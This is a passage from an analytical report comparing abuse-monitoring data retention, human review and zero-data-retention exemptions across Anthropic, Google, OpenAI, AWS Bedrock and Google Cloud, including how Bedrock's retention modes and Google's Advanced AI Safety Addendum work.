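However, a ZDR customer would notice before losing its protection, because its requests to a Covered Model fail with an error message until an administrator turns on retention for a workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). The administrator must first accept Section F in a dialog box, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* as it stood on 5 December 2026. The change applies only to later requests from that workspace, and the customer's other workspaces keep ZDR. The insurer could keep processing medical letters with an older model under ZDR and use Fable 5.2 in a separate workspace for work that involves no patient data.

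The administrator can turn retention off again unless the workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys. This restriction is unfortunate because customers who manage their own keys tend to care most about confidentiality. They should decide about retention before setting up the keys.

Anthropic says it keeps flagged content beyond 30 days in "rare cases". When it launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The retention policy doesn't explain how these classifiers relate to the flags that extend retention, which may come from a different system or need a higher score. Customers therefore can't estimate how much of their content would fall under the two-year limit.

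### How Anthropic can withdraw an exemption

Anthropic ends ZDR for a model by adding it to the list. The policy then applies to every customer on every platform where Anthropic offers the model. So far, Anthropic has designated only models from the Fable and Mythos families, and customers can still use other Claude models under their existing terms. But the policy refers to possible changes in "existing designations" and does not clearly rule out adding a model that customers already use with ZDR.

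Anthropic's list is public, so a customer can check the rule before choosing a model and knows that its own competitors face the same rule. An OpenAI customer may be able to use the newest models under ZDR indefinitely, but it can also receive a notice that applies to no other customer.

The temporary ZDR option for Fable models, mentioned in the previous section, brings Anthropic closer to deciding case by case. Anthropic or a cloud reseller contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered through a form. Companies that build certain products on Claude may also extend the option to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The option excludes the Mythos models. Anthropic can end the arrangement with no stated notice period, "including in response to misuse". A customer that built an important application around this option would need a fallback ready,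 such as an older model that does the job well enough.

### Google's Gemini Developer API

Google sells access to its Gemini models through two services with different terms. The simpler one is the Gemini Developer API, which programmers can use with a key from Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models. The other is part of Google Cloud, which may log prompts sent to many Google models for up to 90 days if classifiers detect suspicious activity.

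Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs from the Developer API for 55 days to detect violations of its rules, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. That is nearly twice the normal limit at OpenAI or Anthropic. The period is the same for paid and unpaid use. Google uses these logs only to enforce its policies and doesn't train models on them.

If an automated system flags a prompt or output, authorised Google employees may read it and confirm or correct the decision. Google may also manually review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. The policy gives no retention period longer than 55 days for flagged content. Taken literally, this would mean that Google deletes the evidence even during an investigation, which seems unlikely, so the policy is probably incomplete.

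Google is more explicit about penalties. It may email the customer to discuss the problem, limit or suspend access, or permanently close the account for serious violations. Closure can extend to "other Google services", which could seriously disrupt a small company that also keeps its email and files with Google. Google's suspension and closure notices include a link for appeals.

Google keeps the same abuse logs for paid and unpaid customers, but its terms for other uses of their content are very different. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), effective 14 May 2024, Google could use content from unpaid services to improve its products. Human reviewers could read and annotate the text for this purpose even if it hadn't been flagged. Google first removed the link to the customer's account, API key and project, but a patient's name in a doctor's letter could still identify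 the patient. Google told customers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information to the unpaid services. For paid services, Google didn't use content to improve its products and acted as a data processor.

This division was still in place more recently. A July 2026 record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quoted the clause on separating text from the customer's account. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* also distinguishes free use, which may help improve Google's products, from paid use, which doesn't. The 2024 terms made an exception for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where the paid rules on data applied even to free services.

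For paying customers, the record that a prompt was flagged may have less protection than the prompt itself. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* put usage details such as "safety filter triggers" under terms that treat Google as a controller, meaning a company that decides for itself why and how it uses personal data. Google handled the prompt on the customer's instructions, so it had more freedom over the record than over the prompt.

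### Applying for ZDR at Google

Google also offers ZDR for the Developer API, one project at a time, according to its documentation. After approval, Google removes prompts, responses and identifying metadata, such as IP addresses, before writing the logs. On paper, this goes further than the equivalent exemptions at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms mainly cover the content itself. The customer must also avoid features that store data, including file uploads and Google Search grounding, which lets the model base its answers on search results.

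In practice, many customers haven't been able to find out how to apply for zero data retention. In *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, T_tax asked how to get it for a small business application that processes sensitive documents. More than a dozen messages followed, many from other customers with the same question. One runs a European service that helps teachers assess pupils' handwritten essays. Another, a South Korean fortune-telling service, had blocked its users' data from reaching Gemini until Google approved its project.

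A Google representative contacted some of these customers privately, then posted a link to the documentation they had already read and recommended Google Cloud's service for businesses that wanted to manage the controls themselves. One customer replied angrily that the documentation did not explain how to make a request. The customer who started a second thread, *How to request project-level ZDR for Gemini Developer API*, had the same problem.

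Google may have approved some projects through private messages, and people who got ZDR easily would have had no reason to post about it. Still, a small business shouldn't choose the Developer API assuming it will get the exemption. Google's abuse-monitoring policy doesn't mention ZDR, so it doesn't list grounds for withdrawing an approval either.

Several customers on the forum pointed out that they had already disabled developer logging, but that setting doesn't affect any abuse-monitoring logs, which Google keeps separately. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes developer logs as the customer's own records, private to the customer's project unless the customer chooses to share them with Google as feedback. For billed projects created since 26 October 2026, developer logging is on by default for both of the API's main ways of generating text. A new paying customer may therefore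 start with two stored copies of each prompt and be able to turn off only one.

Mistral, a French model developer, appears to exempt ZDR customers more broadly than Anthropic does. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* quotes a clause from Mistral's terms under which Mistral acts as a controller when it uses personal data for automated moderation, including abuse monitoring on its API, except where ZDR is active. Read literally, this means Mistral does not monitor ZDR traffic for abuse, whereas Anthropic still runs its classifiers on ZDR traffic but forgoes most of the storage.

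### Direct-purchase terms by date

In the table, "content" means prompts and outputs. The dates show when the stated version was in use, and "undated" means no version date is available.

| Arrangement | What the developer keeps for abuse monitoring | What a flag changes | Who may read the content | Exemption and withdrawal | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Content for up to 30 days on most endpoints | OpenAI may keep it longer to prevent harm; no stated maximum | Not specified | OpenAI approves exemptions | 23 November 2026 |
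| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | No content, apart from certain flagged images | Normally nothing for text | Reviewers of those images | OpenAI can exclude a model for one customer after written notice | 23 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted content, including flagged requests and a sample | Automated review | No one, unless the law requires it | Replaces an exemption after written notice; no reason required | 23 November 2026 |
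| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content only; period not stated | Storage and possible human review | OpenAI's reviewers | Replaces an exemption after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks | 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, standard API | Content for up to 30 days | Content for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 | Not specified | Anthropic approves ZDR for each organisation | Undated |
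| Anthropic, ZDR | Classifier results but no content | Content for up to 2 years | Not specified | Doesn't cover Covered Models without Anthropic's authorisation | 25 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Content for at least 30 days | Content for up to 2 years | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Temporary ZDR for some Fable customers; Anthropic can withdraw it | 24 November 2026; access rules from 9 June 2026 |
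| Gemini Developer API, paid | Content for 55 days | Possible human review; no longer period stated | Authorised Google employees | ZDR for approved projects; customers report no published way to apply | Undated |
| Gemini Developer API, unpaid | Content for 55 days; Google may also use it to improve products | Possible human review; no longer period stated | Authorised employees; product reviewers even without a flag | Paid data rules apply in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Abuse monitoring undated; other terms 14 May 2024 |

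## Terms for models bought through Amazon Bedrock

Many companies bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock because Anthropic would never see their prompts. AWS dropped that promise for Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 September. But AWS now stores everything customers send to those models for up to 30 days, and its own employees may read some of it. For OpenAI's commercial models, AWS stores only what a classifier flags. For the other models on Bedrock, it stores nothing for abuse detection, except possibly images that look like child sexual abuse material.

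### How the terms changed in 2026

AWS originally told customers that Bedrock did not store their content or share it with model developers, and that there was "no human access to input and output data". AWS's Service Terms, which bind both AWS and the customer, were less specific. Until the end of May 2026, they provided for automated detection of harmful content and for reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

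On 1 June, AWS amended the contract so that it could store content for up to 30 days to look for breaches of its own rules or the developers' rules (ConductAtlas, 2026). The new sentence wasn't limited to particular models. AWS also removed a reference to "related information sharing with third parties" from the same clause. Eight days later, it began asking customers to agree to such sharing.

Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock on 9 June. According to AWS's launch post, to use it customers first had to choose a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS store their content and share it with Anthropic. Anthropic required human review and 30 days of storage. Near the end of the post, AWS warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Yet in a shorter product notice on the same day, AWS (2026) wrote that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure" and mentioned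 no exception for Fable 5, which would have misled a buyer who read only the notice.

The contract matched the launch post. ConductAtlas (2026) shows that on 9 June AWS added clause 50.12.2.2, which required customers using certain Anthropic models to let AWS share their content and related metadata with Anthropic. Anthropic would handle the data under its own data processing addendum. The same version limited storage to models on a published list. It also expanded AWS's right to read content, which had covered only apparent child sexual abuse material, to cover any potential violation. Critics focused on the transfer to Anthropic, but AWS's wider right to read content is the part that has lasted.

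It was unclear where the prompts would be stored. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that Anthropic's support article placed them inside the customer's AWS environment, while AWS said they left it. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data on AWS's machines.

Fable 5 was withdrawn from Bedrock three days after its launch. On 12 June, AWS updated its post to report that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export-control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Other Claude models on Bedrock kept working. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the two models' general return to 1 July, though they may have returned to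 Bedrock later. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* lists Fable 5 among the supported models whose sample code AWS revised on 19 August.

The permission that customers had given stayed in place after the model was withdrawn. *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese company Classmethod, reports that when a tester there checked an AWS account in September, it was still set to provider_data_share, with a timestamp of 9 June. An account with this setting could have started sending content to Fable 5 again when the model returned, without anyone agreeing a second time.

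AWS replaced the arrangement on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, AWS requires a new setting called aws_review and explains that Amazon personnel carry out the review and that the model doesn't require sharing with its developer. Classmethod's tester switched the account to aws_review that day. The Service Terms of 20 August still contained the transfer clause, and ConductAtlas (2026) shows that AWS deleted it in the 1 September version. AWS may have built the new setting slightly earlier, but its change log has no entry for it up to 24 August.

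The contract still includes the sentence about AWS's own review. The customer agrees that if AWS detects a potential violation, AWS "may review the Service inputs and outputs to determine if a violation has occurred".

AWS now says Bedrock doesn't share content with model developers "today". AWS doesn't explain what happened to prompts customers sent to Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September. If Anthropic received them, it should have deleted most within weeks, but its general rule allows it to keep flagged text for two years. A company that used Fable 5 on Bedrock that summer should probably ask AWS and Anthropic what they still hold.

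### How the current setting works

AWS calls the setting a data retention mode. The current rules come from a version of its documentation that covers Fable 5.2, so they date from 9 November 2026 or later. AWS ranks four modes from strictest to most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | No storage of content |
| default | Storage by AWS if the model's own policy calls for it |
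| aws_review | Storage by AWS, and reading by AWS staff if the developer requires it |
| provider_data_share | Officially, sharing with the developer; in practice the same as aws_review, because AWS no longer supports sharing |

There is also a value called "inherit", which means that the customer has made no choice at that level. New accounts and projects start with it. (A project is a subdivision of an AWS account, such as one application.)

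When a request arrives, Bedrock first works out which mode applies:

effective mode = the first value other than "inherit" among project, account and model default, in that order

A project's setting overrides the account's, and the model's default applies only if the customer has set neither. Bedrock then checks the effective mode against the model's "allowed_modes", a list of the modes under which that model will run, and refuses the request if the mode isn't on the list.

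If the request runs, the strictest mode on the model's list determines what AWS stores. The customer's setting is only an upper limit on what AWS may do, so a permissive setting doesn't make AWS store content the model doesn't require.

For example, suppose the insurer from the earlier sections uses two models from one account and leaves its projects on "inherit". Claude Opus 4.8 allows all four modes. Claude Fable 5.2 allows only aws_review and provider_data_share. The insurer tries two account settings:

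| Account setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Runs; AWS stores nothing | Bedrock refuses the request |
| aws_review | Runs; AWS stores nothing | Runs; AWS stores all content for up to 30 days and may read it |

Switching to aws_review gives the insurer access to Fable 5.2 and changes nothing for Opus 4.8. Classmethod warned that prompts sent from an account in this mode become subject to retention and review, but according to AWS's documentation, this applies only to models that require it. The insurer could leave the account on aws_review and set its claims project to "none". The claims software could then use Opus 4.8 but couldn't send a doctor's letter to Fable 5.2 by mistake.

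The project setting is available only through bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's two addresses. Since 15 August, AWS has recommended the other, bedrock-runtime, for new applications. AWS's specification sheet, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists bedrock-mantle as available for that model in only one region, which is a US government region. An ordinary commercial customer that wants Fable 5.1 therefore has to opt in for its whole account in the region where it uses the model. To keep other teams from using the model, the customer would need a separate AWS account or rules about which employees' software may call it.

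In *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide written for AWS, Fuentes describes having to change the setting at both addresses in June before Fable 5 would run. After the first change, the model still behaved as if the account had no setting. An auditor who wants to know a company's actual setting should therefore check both.

AWS can change a model's list of allowed modes, and it has already done so for Opus 4.8. In June, AWS listed the model as allowing default and provider_data_share but not "none", and described its content as "retained by AWS only". Elsewhere in the same document, however, AWS wrote that it didn't retain Opus 4.8's answers to requests that Fable 5 had refused. Taken literally, the June rules would have blocked Opus 4.8 for any customer who chose "none". AWS has since added "none" to the model's list. Farris complained in June that AWS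 hadn't explained how it would notify customers if a model they already used changed its retention policy, and the current documentation still doesn't promise notice. Customers can look up a model's list through bedrock-mantle, so they could have their software check it regularly.

### What AWS keeps for OpenAI and Fable models

AWS's page on abuse detection sets different rules for the two developers' models. Under a version from between 1 September and 9 November 2026, AWS keeps traffic for OpenAI's models only if a classifier flags it, for up to 30 days. This rule excludes four models, including gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. In both cases, automated systems check the stored content after the customer has received the model's answer.

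In the first invented case in the detection section, classifiers flagged 10,940 of a million requests. If Bedrock's classifiers flagged requests at the same rate, AWS would store 10,940 requests for an OpenAI model and all one million for a Fable model.

However, the terms for OpenAI's models probably surprise more customers. Customers must change a setting before they can use a Fable model on Bedrock. If they have never changed that setting, an OpenAI model runs under its default policy, which appears to include storing flagged content. Eligible customers can ask AWS for full zero data retention (ZDR) on these models.

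AWS is inconsistent about which Fable requests its staff may read. Its abuse-detection page limits potential human review to flagged traffic, but its retention documentation describes review as possible "on any request". The Service Terms allow review after AWS detects a potential violation, which is closer to the narrower version. A customer negotiating with AWS could reasonably ask it to confirm that version in writing, since it would make 10,940 requests readable rather than a million.

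For OpenAI's models, the abuse-detection page mentions only automated checks. But the sentence in the Service Terms about reviewing potential violations isn't limited to Anthropic's models, so AWS employees may also be able to read flagged requests to OpenAI's models.

Even so, a customer's content may be stored for less time on Bedrock than with the developer. By default, OpenAI logs nearly every API request from direct customers for up to 30 days, while AWS stores only flagged requests. Anthropic may keep direct customers' flagged text for up to two years. On Bedrock, AWS gives a maximum of 30 days for Fable content and doesn't give a longer one for flagged content, although the Service Terms allow longer storage where the law requires it. If the doctor's letter is flagged by mistake, it should therefore be stored for up to a month on Bedrock, instead of up to two years with Anthropic.

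According to its specification sheet, Fable 5.1 has "materially higher" refusal rates than earlier Claude models. When it refuses a request, the customer's software can retry the request on an older model such as Opus 4.8. AWS said in June that the retry followed the older model's data rules. The original request still went to a Fable model, so AWS presumably keeps that copy. A virus laboratory whose ordinary work triggers many refusals could leave a large store of flagged prompts at AWS while getting most of its answers from a model that requires no storage.

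These rules can also apply to customers who don't call Bedrock themselves. Many AWS products run on Bedrock, and its abuse detection may apply to them. On 1 September, AWS added to its terms for Kiro, its programming assistant, that this abuse detection includes retention and potential human review when the user selects certain models. An engineer who picks a Fable model in Kiro could have the company's source code stored for 30 days without realizing that the request went through Bedrock.

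If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It can suspend access if nobody answers. Large companies often register AWS accounts to a shared mailbox, so they should make sure someone reads it.

### Storage in other regions

AWS groups its data centres into Regions, such as Frankfurt or Northern Virginia. Under cross-region inference, Bedrock can send a request from one Region to another for processing. If the model requires retention, AWS stores the content in the Region that processed the request.

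Customers who use Fable 5.1 on bedrock-runtime cannot keep their requests within one Region. Those in most US Regions can keep them within the United States, but Frankfurt, Paris, Ireland and the other European Regions offer only the "Global" route, which can send a request anywhere in the world. AWS intends this route for customers with no restrictions on where their data goes. If the insurer called Fable 5.1 from Frankfurt, AWS could process the doctor's letter on another continent and store it there for up to 30 days. Canadian customers can choose a narrower route, but it may send requests to the United States.

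On a global route, the letter would leave Europe even with a model that requires no storage, but no copy would remain abroad. The choice of route therefore matters more for models that require storage. Buyers can easily miss this because Frankfurt is on the list of Regions where Fable 5.1 is available. The list shows where customers can send requests from, which may be far from where AWS processes them.

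The retention mode is set separately for each Region. If the insurer sets its account to "none" in Frankfurt but forgets to change Ireland, the setting there remains "inherit". Fable models still would not run in Ireland, because they need explicit permission. But AWS could store flagged requests to OpenAI's models under those models' default policy.

### Blocking the setting across a company

A company with many AWS accounts can use a service control policy to centrally restrict what anyone in those accounts can do. AWS publishes two sample policies for retention. One allows only the "none" mode. The other permits "default" but blocks aws_review and provider_data_share, which suits a company that accepts automated checks on stored content but doesn't want AWS employees reading it. Staff cannot turn on the Fable models under either policy.

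The stricter policy stops people from switching to a permissive setting but doesn't change existing settings, so AWS's description of it as "ensuring no inference data is ever retained" seems too strong. An account that nobody has configured stays on "inherit" and follows each model's default. The company therefore also has to set every account to "none" in every Region it uses. AWS re:Post's *automate bedrock zero data retention across all accounts in your organization* provides a script that does this across a company's accounts.

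The same limitation affects advice InfoQ gave in June. After AWS withdrew Fable 5, InfoQ recommended that companies that had opted in deploy the blocking policy to restore zero retention. The policy alone would have left those accounts on provider_data_share. They needed to change the setting first and then block further changes.

Companies also need to notice when someone changes the setting, and Farris reported a monitoring gap at launch. AWS records administrative actions in a log called CloudTrail, which many companies' security tools watch for suspicious changes. Actions taken through bedrock-mantle appear there under a different source name from other Bedrock actions, so a tool set up to watch ordinary Bedrock activity would have missed them. AWS's list of logged bedrock-mantle events also omitted the most important one, a change to the whole account's retention mode. Farris couldn't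 be sure that CloudTrail recorded this change and advised companies to test it themselves. A change made through Bedrock's older administrative interface did appear in the log.

Farris also warned that anyone with a bedrock-mantle key could change the mode for a whole account. This was probably an overstatement, because Fuentes noted that changing the setting requires a specific permission, which keys with minimal permissions lack. The gap was most dangerous for companies that freely hand out keys with broad permissions. It is less serious now that an unnoticed change exposes content to AWS rather than Anthropic. But AWS still supports bedrock-mantle, so companies should set alarms for both source names.

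### What Anthropic still learns about Bedrock customers

Clause 50.12.5 of the Service Terms allows AWS to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, such as Anthropic, as long as that information doesn't include the customer's content. The clause doesn't list what AWS may share. It could cover how much a customer uses a model, and its wording doesn't prevent AWS from telling Anthropic that a customer's requests have raised many flags.

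On 15 June, AWS added a more specific provision, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded. Some Anthropic products, such as Claude Code, may attach metadata to the requests they send through Bedrock. AWS may tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present so that Anthropic can measure how much use comes from each product. If the insurer's programmers use Claude Code through Bedrock, Anthropic may learn this, but the provision doesn't let it see their code.

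Anthropic also has its own contract with these customers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models and reproduces the 18 August 2025 version of its commercial terms. Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about whether they follow its usage policy, including requests to verify their identity. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy. So Anthropic could investigate a Bedrock customer by asking questions, even though it can't open the stored prompts. The customer might then choose to share some text to show that it followed the policy.

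The commercial terms also incorporate Anthropic's Service Specific Terms. Section F, described in the previous section, lets Anthropic retain and review content from Covered Models. Under AWS's present arrangement, Anthropic receives no content from Bedrock. Still, a careful lawyer might want Anthropic to confirm that Bedrock customers haven't agreed in advance to let it retain and review their content.

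### Whether Bedrock is still neutral

Farris's main criticism in June was that AWS had removed the reason to buy through Bedrock. Companies had used it as a neutral intermediary that kept their data away from the model developers. Without that protection, Farris wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". InfoQ reported that the guarantee had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews, and quoted a German user who called its loss a "deal breaker".

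Data sharing would have made Anthropic a subprocessor with access to prompts and outputs, so companies would have had to amend their data processing agreements, update their lists of subprocessors and reconsider their legal basis for each use. Farris accepted that the requirement came from Anthropic but blamed AWS for introducing it without warning. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning on data sharing, but the policy for blocking sharing came later and without an announcement.

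The September change addresses most of this criticism. Anthropic no longer receives the content, and AWS changed the contract as well as the documentation. A company that had approved AWS but not Anthropic to read its data can now use the Fable models on roughly the terms it expected, if it accepts storage and review by AWS. The change does little about Farris's other worry, the CLOUD Act, but the June terms hadn't made that problem much worse, because AWS is also an American company.

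Before June, AWS told customers that nobody could read their content, and it has not returned to that position. Customers whose rules forbid any outside reader may find access by an AWS employee just as unacceptable as access by an Anthropic employee.

Anthropic also still strongly influences what AWS does with the data. AWS stores and reviews Fable content because Anthropic made this a condition of offering the models. When it released Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) noted that Covered Models carry these extra policies "wherever they're offered". Exemptions depend on Anthropic too. In an autumn version of its documentation, AWS told customers who wanted ZDR for Claude to contact Anthropic. In the later version, AWS tells them to contact AWS instead, but they must qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Keeping customers' prompts from Anthropic is a real protection, but Bedrock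 still enforces Anthropic's rules on those prompts, so it is less neutral than Farris had in mind.

AWS could also reverse the change. It has kept provider_data_share, ranked as the most permissive mode, and tells customers who already use it that they don't need to do anything. If AWS resumed sharing, accounts still in that mode would already have the technical permission. AWS would presumably have to restore the contract clause first, but in June it introduced the clause and the model on the same day. Customers who opted in that month should switch to aws_review, which gives them the same models and doesn't permit sharing.

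## Terms for models bought through Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, what happens to a flagged prompt depends on the model, the customer's contract with Google, and sometimes the customer project the request came from.

Google sells models through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. By November 2026, the platform offered Google's Gemini models, the Google-managed version of Claude, and OpenAI's models. Google Cloud applies three sets of abuse-monitoring rules on the platform, described here in their 23 November 2026 version. Anthropic's direct terms apply to the Anthropic-managed version of Claude.

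### Ordinary Google models

The first set covers Google's own models unless Google has put them in a special category. If classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer about them. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may cut off access to the Agent Platform or to other Google Cloud services. For some companies, losing those other services could take down databases and websites unrelated to AI.

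This is a particular risk for a company that serves many users through one project, because one user's abuse could lead Google to suspend everyone. Since 11 November, the company has been able to attach an anonymous user ID to each request so that Google can trace a violation to one person, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The feature works for Gemini and for Veo, Google's video model. The notes don't mention Claude or OpenAI's models.

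The logging rule applies only to customers on the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service, the standard contract that customers accept online. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which larger organisations typically sign, are exempt by default. Google could therefore log a two-doctor practice's prompts but not identical prompts that a hospital group sends to the same Gemini model. Google doesn't explain the difference, but the reason may be that it knows its larger customers better.

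The terms have become worse for smaller customers over the past year. In September 2025, Google kept flagged prompts for 30 days and exempted customers who paid by invoice. By August 2026, it kept them for up to 90 days and had dropped the exemption, but it still offered a form for requesting an opt-out. The form no longer appears in the November version. Google may still grant exceptions privately, but a small business on the online terms has no published way to ask for one. Google's forum advice to customers who couldn't get zero data retention (ZDR) on the Gemini Developer API was to consider Google Cloud, and these changes weaken that advice.

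Even a customer that is exempt from abuse logging doesn't automatically have zero data retention (ZDR). According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models that support caching may keep data derived from prompts on disk for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns caching off. If the insurer's software lets Gemini look things up in Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days. With Google Maps, it stores prompts and outputs for 30 days. The customer can prevent the Search or Maps storage only by not using that feature.

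### Google Frontier Models

Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for the models it designates as Google Frontier Models, even if nothing has been flagged. It keeps the logs inside the customer's environment and doesn't charge for them. Software turns the text into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. In text matching, a shingle is a short run of consecutive words, and comparing the shingles of two texts shows how much they overlap. Google doesn't explain how it uses them here, but the method would work well for finding a jailbreak that someone has sent hundreds of times with small changes.

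For these models, the contract type affects who may read the logs. Section 34 of Google's Service Specific Terms, which governs the models, gives Google no right to human review, but a separate clause still lets Google's staff read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms. A master agreement therefore prevents Google's staff from reading flagged prompts but no longer prevents Google from storing them.

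Google describes this arrangement as meeting ZDR standards for customers with a master agreement, because the logs stay in the customer's environment and nobody at Google reads them. This is a looser use of the term than at OpenAI and Anthropic, where ZDR normally means that the provider doesn't store the content at all. Google's version may satisfy a company that mainly worries about outside readers, but one whose rules forbid any stored copy shouldn't rely on the label.

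The shorter time limit can also be misleading, because Google may hold more data under it. Suppose a customer on the online terms sends a million requests every 30 days, and classifiers flag 10,940 of them, as in the first invented case in the detection section. With an ordinary Gemini model, Google would hold at most three months of flagged prompts, or about 33,000, at any time. With a Frontier Model, it could hold a million prompts and their responses.

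Customers may find it hard to tell which models are in this category. Google's abuse-monitoring page lists only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a variant for security work. But Google's release notes of 18 November designated Gemini 4 Neon, a general-purpose model, as a Google Frontier Model under Section 34. Five days later, Google placed the security variant of Neon under Section 31 and referred readers to the abuse-monitoring page for details, but that page doesn't mention Section 31. Google also called another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, "Google's frontier model" without citing either section. A customer should check the release note for the exact model it plans to use and ask Google if the note is unclear.

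### Other developers' Advanced AI

The strictest rules apply to outside developers' models that Google designates as Advanced AI. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, even if the customer has a master agreement. The category includes all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, but not the other OpenAI models on the platform.

Recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models count as Advanced AI only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which requires a special setting. Google Cloud advertises Claude Opus 5 as compatible with ZDR in *Claude Opus 5 is now available on Agent Platform*.

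For OpenAI's models, Google's default is much broader than Amazon's, because AWS stores only flagged traffic for most of them.

Google changed one sentence about these logs between August and November. Under the August version, only Google ran the automated tools that search the logs. The November version says "Google and Model Providers", so Anthropic's or OpenAI's software may now analyse them too. Google doesn't specify whether that software runs on Google's machines or whether any text reaches the developer.

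Under all three sets of rules, Google doesn't encrypt the abuse logs with keys the customer manages, so the customer can't make them unreadable by withdrawing a key.

The customer may also lack its own record of a flagged prompt. Anthropic recommends that customers use Google's logging service, but in July 2026 Google Cloud supported it for Claude only on regional endpoints, which keep requests in one named region. According to Anthropic, these endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Unless Google has since extended the service, the insurer would have to build its own logging for Fable. Without it, the insurer might be unable to look up a flagged prompt that Google asked about.

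### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum, clause by clause

Customers agree to this monitoring by accepting Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July 2026. An employee accepts it in Google's online console, once for each project, and confirms that they have the authority to bind the company. The administrator role for the AI platform includes permission to accept the addendum, so an engineer could accept terms that the company's lawyers have never seen. Google suggests that companies restrict this permission or block the models.

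Accepting the addendum once covers anything Google designates as Advanced AI in that project. If the insurer's engineers accepted it in August to try Fable 5, they wouldn't have to accept it again before using GPT Astra in the same project. The lawyers might have approved Anthropic's model without considering OpenAI's.

In clause 1(b), the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account, keep them for up to 30 days and review them, regardless of any choices the customer made earlier. Calling this an "instruction" lets Google remain a data processor while it carries out checks that the customer may not want. Storage outside the account differs from the rule for Google Frontier Models, and the customer presumably can't inspect or delete these logs itself.

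The same clause allows human review "as necessary" by authorised personnel with a need to know. It doesn't limit review to flagged content, although Google's abuse-monitoring page describes employees assessing flagged prompts. AWS's terms for Fable have the same ambiguity. In both cases, a customer could ask for written confirmation that human review is limited to flagged content.

Clause 1(c) limits the review to checking that use is safe and permitted. This includes checking for breaches of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions", which probably covers the developers' own usage policies as well as Google's. Under clause 1(d), Google's usual data processing terms apply, and Google must delete the content automatically once it has finished. The addendum doesn't set a longer retention period for flagged content. If a classifier wrongly flags the doctor's letter, Google should delete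 it within 30 days.

The 27 May version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* set a 60-day limit, twice the period Anthropic required when it released Fable 5 two weeks later. The July revision cut the limit to 30 days and added that Google can agree to other terms in writing. Neither version states which limit applies to a project that accepted the addendum before the change, although the main contract may settle this.

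In clause 1(a), Google promises 30 days' notice before it designates a generally available feature as Advanced AI, which gives customers some time to move if they already use the model being designated. The promise doesn't cover previews or help with a model that Google designates on the day of its release. It also appears only in the addendum, so a customer that has never accepted the addendum can't rely on it.

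If the addendum conflicts with the rest of the contract on Advanced AI, the addendum prevails. A bank that negotiated a ban on human review in its master agreement could lose that protection for one project if an engineer clicks "accept". The addendum preserves Google's ban on training and its promises about where it stores data. The addendum lasts as long as the project. The customer may stop using the models at any time, but the addendum provides no way to withdraw acceptance.

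When a business buys Google Cloud through a reseller, such as an IT consultancy, the reseller accepts the addendum. If the customer isn't on Google's own terms of service, the reseller must write equivalent duties into its contract with the customer and give Google the right to enforce them directly. An insurer that bought this way could therefore owe duties to Google under its contract with the reseller, without having signed anything with Google.

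The combined effect is that one company can have several sets of terms for the same model family:

| Model and project | Customer on online terms | Customer with a master agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google may store flagged prompts for up to 90 days; staff may read them | No abuse logs |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google may store all content for up to 30 days; staff may read flagged prompts | Same storage, no human review |
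| Claude Opus 5, ordinary use | No abuse logs listed | No abuse logs listed |
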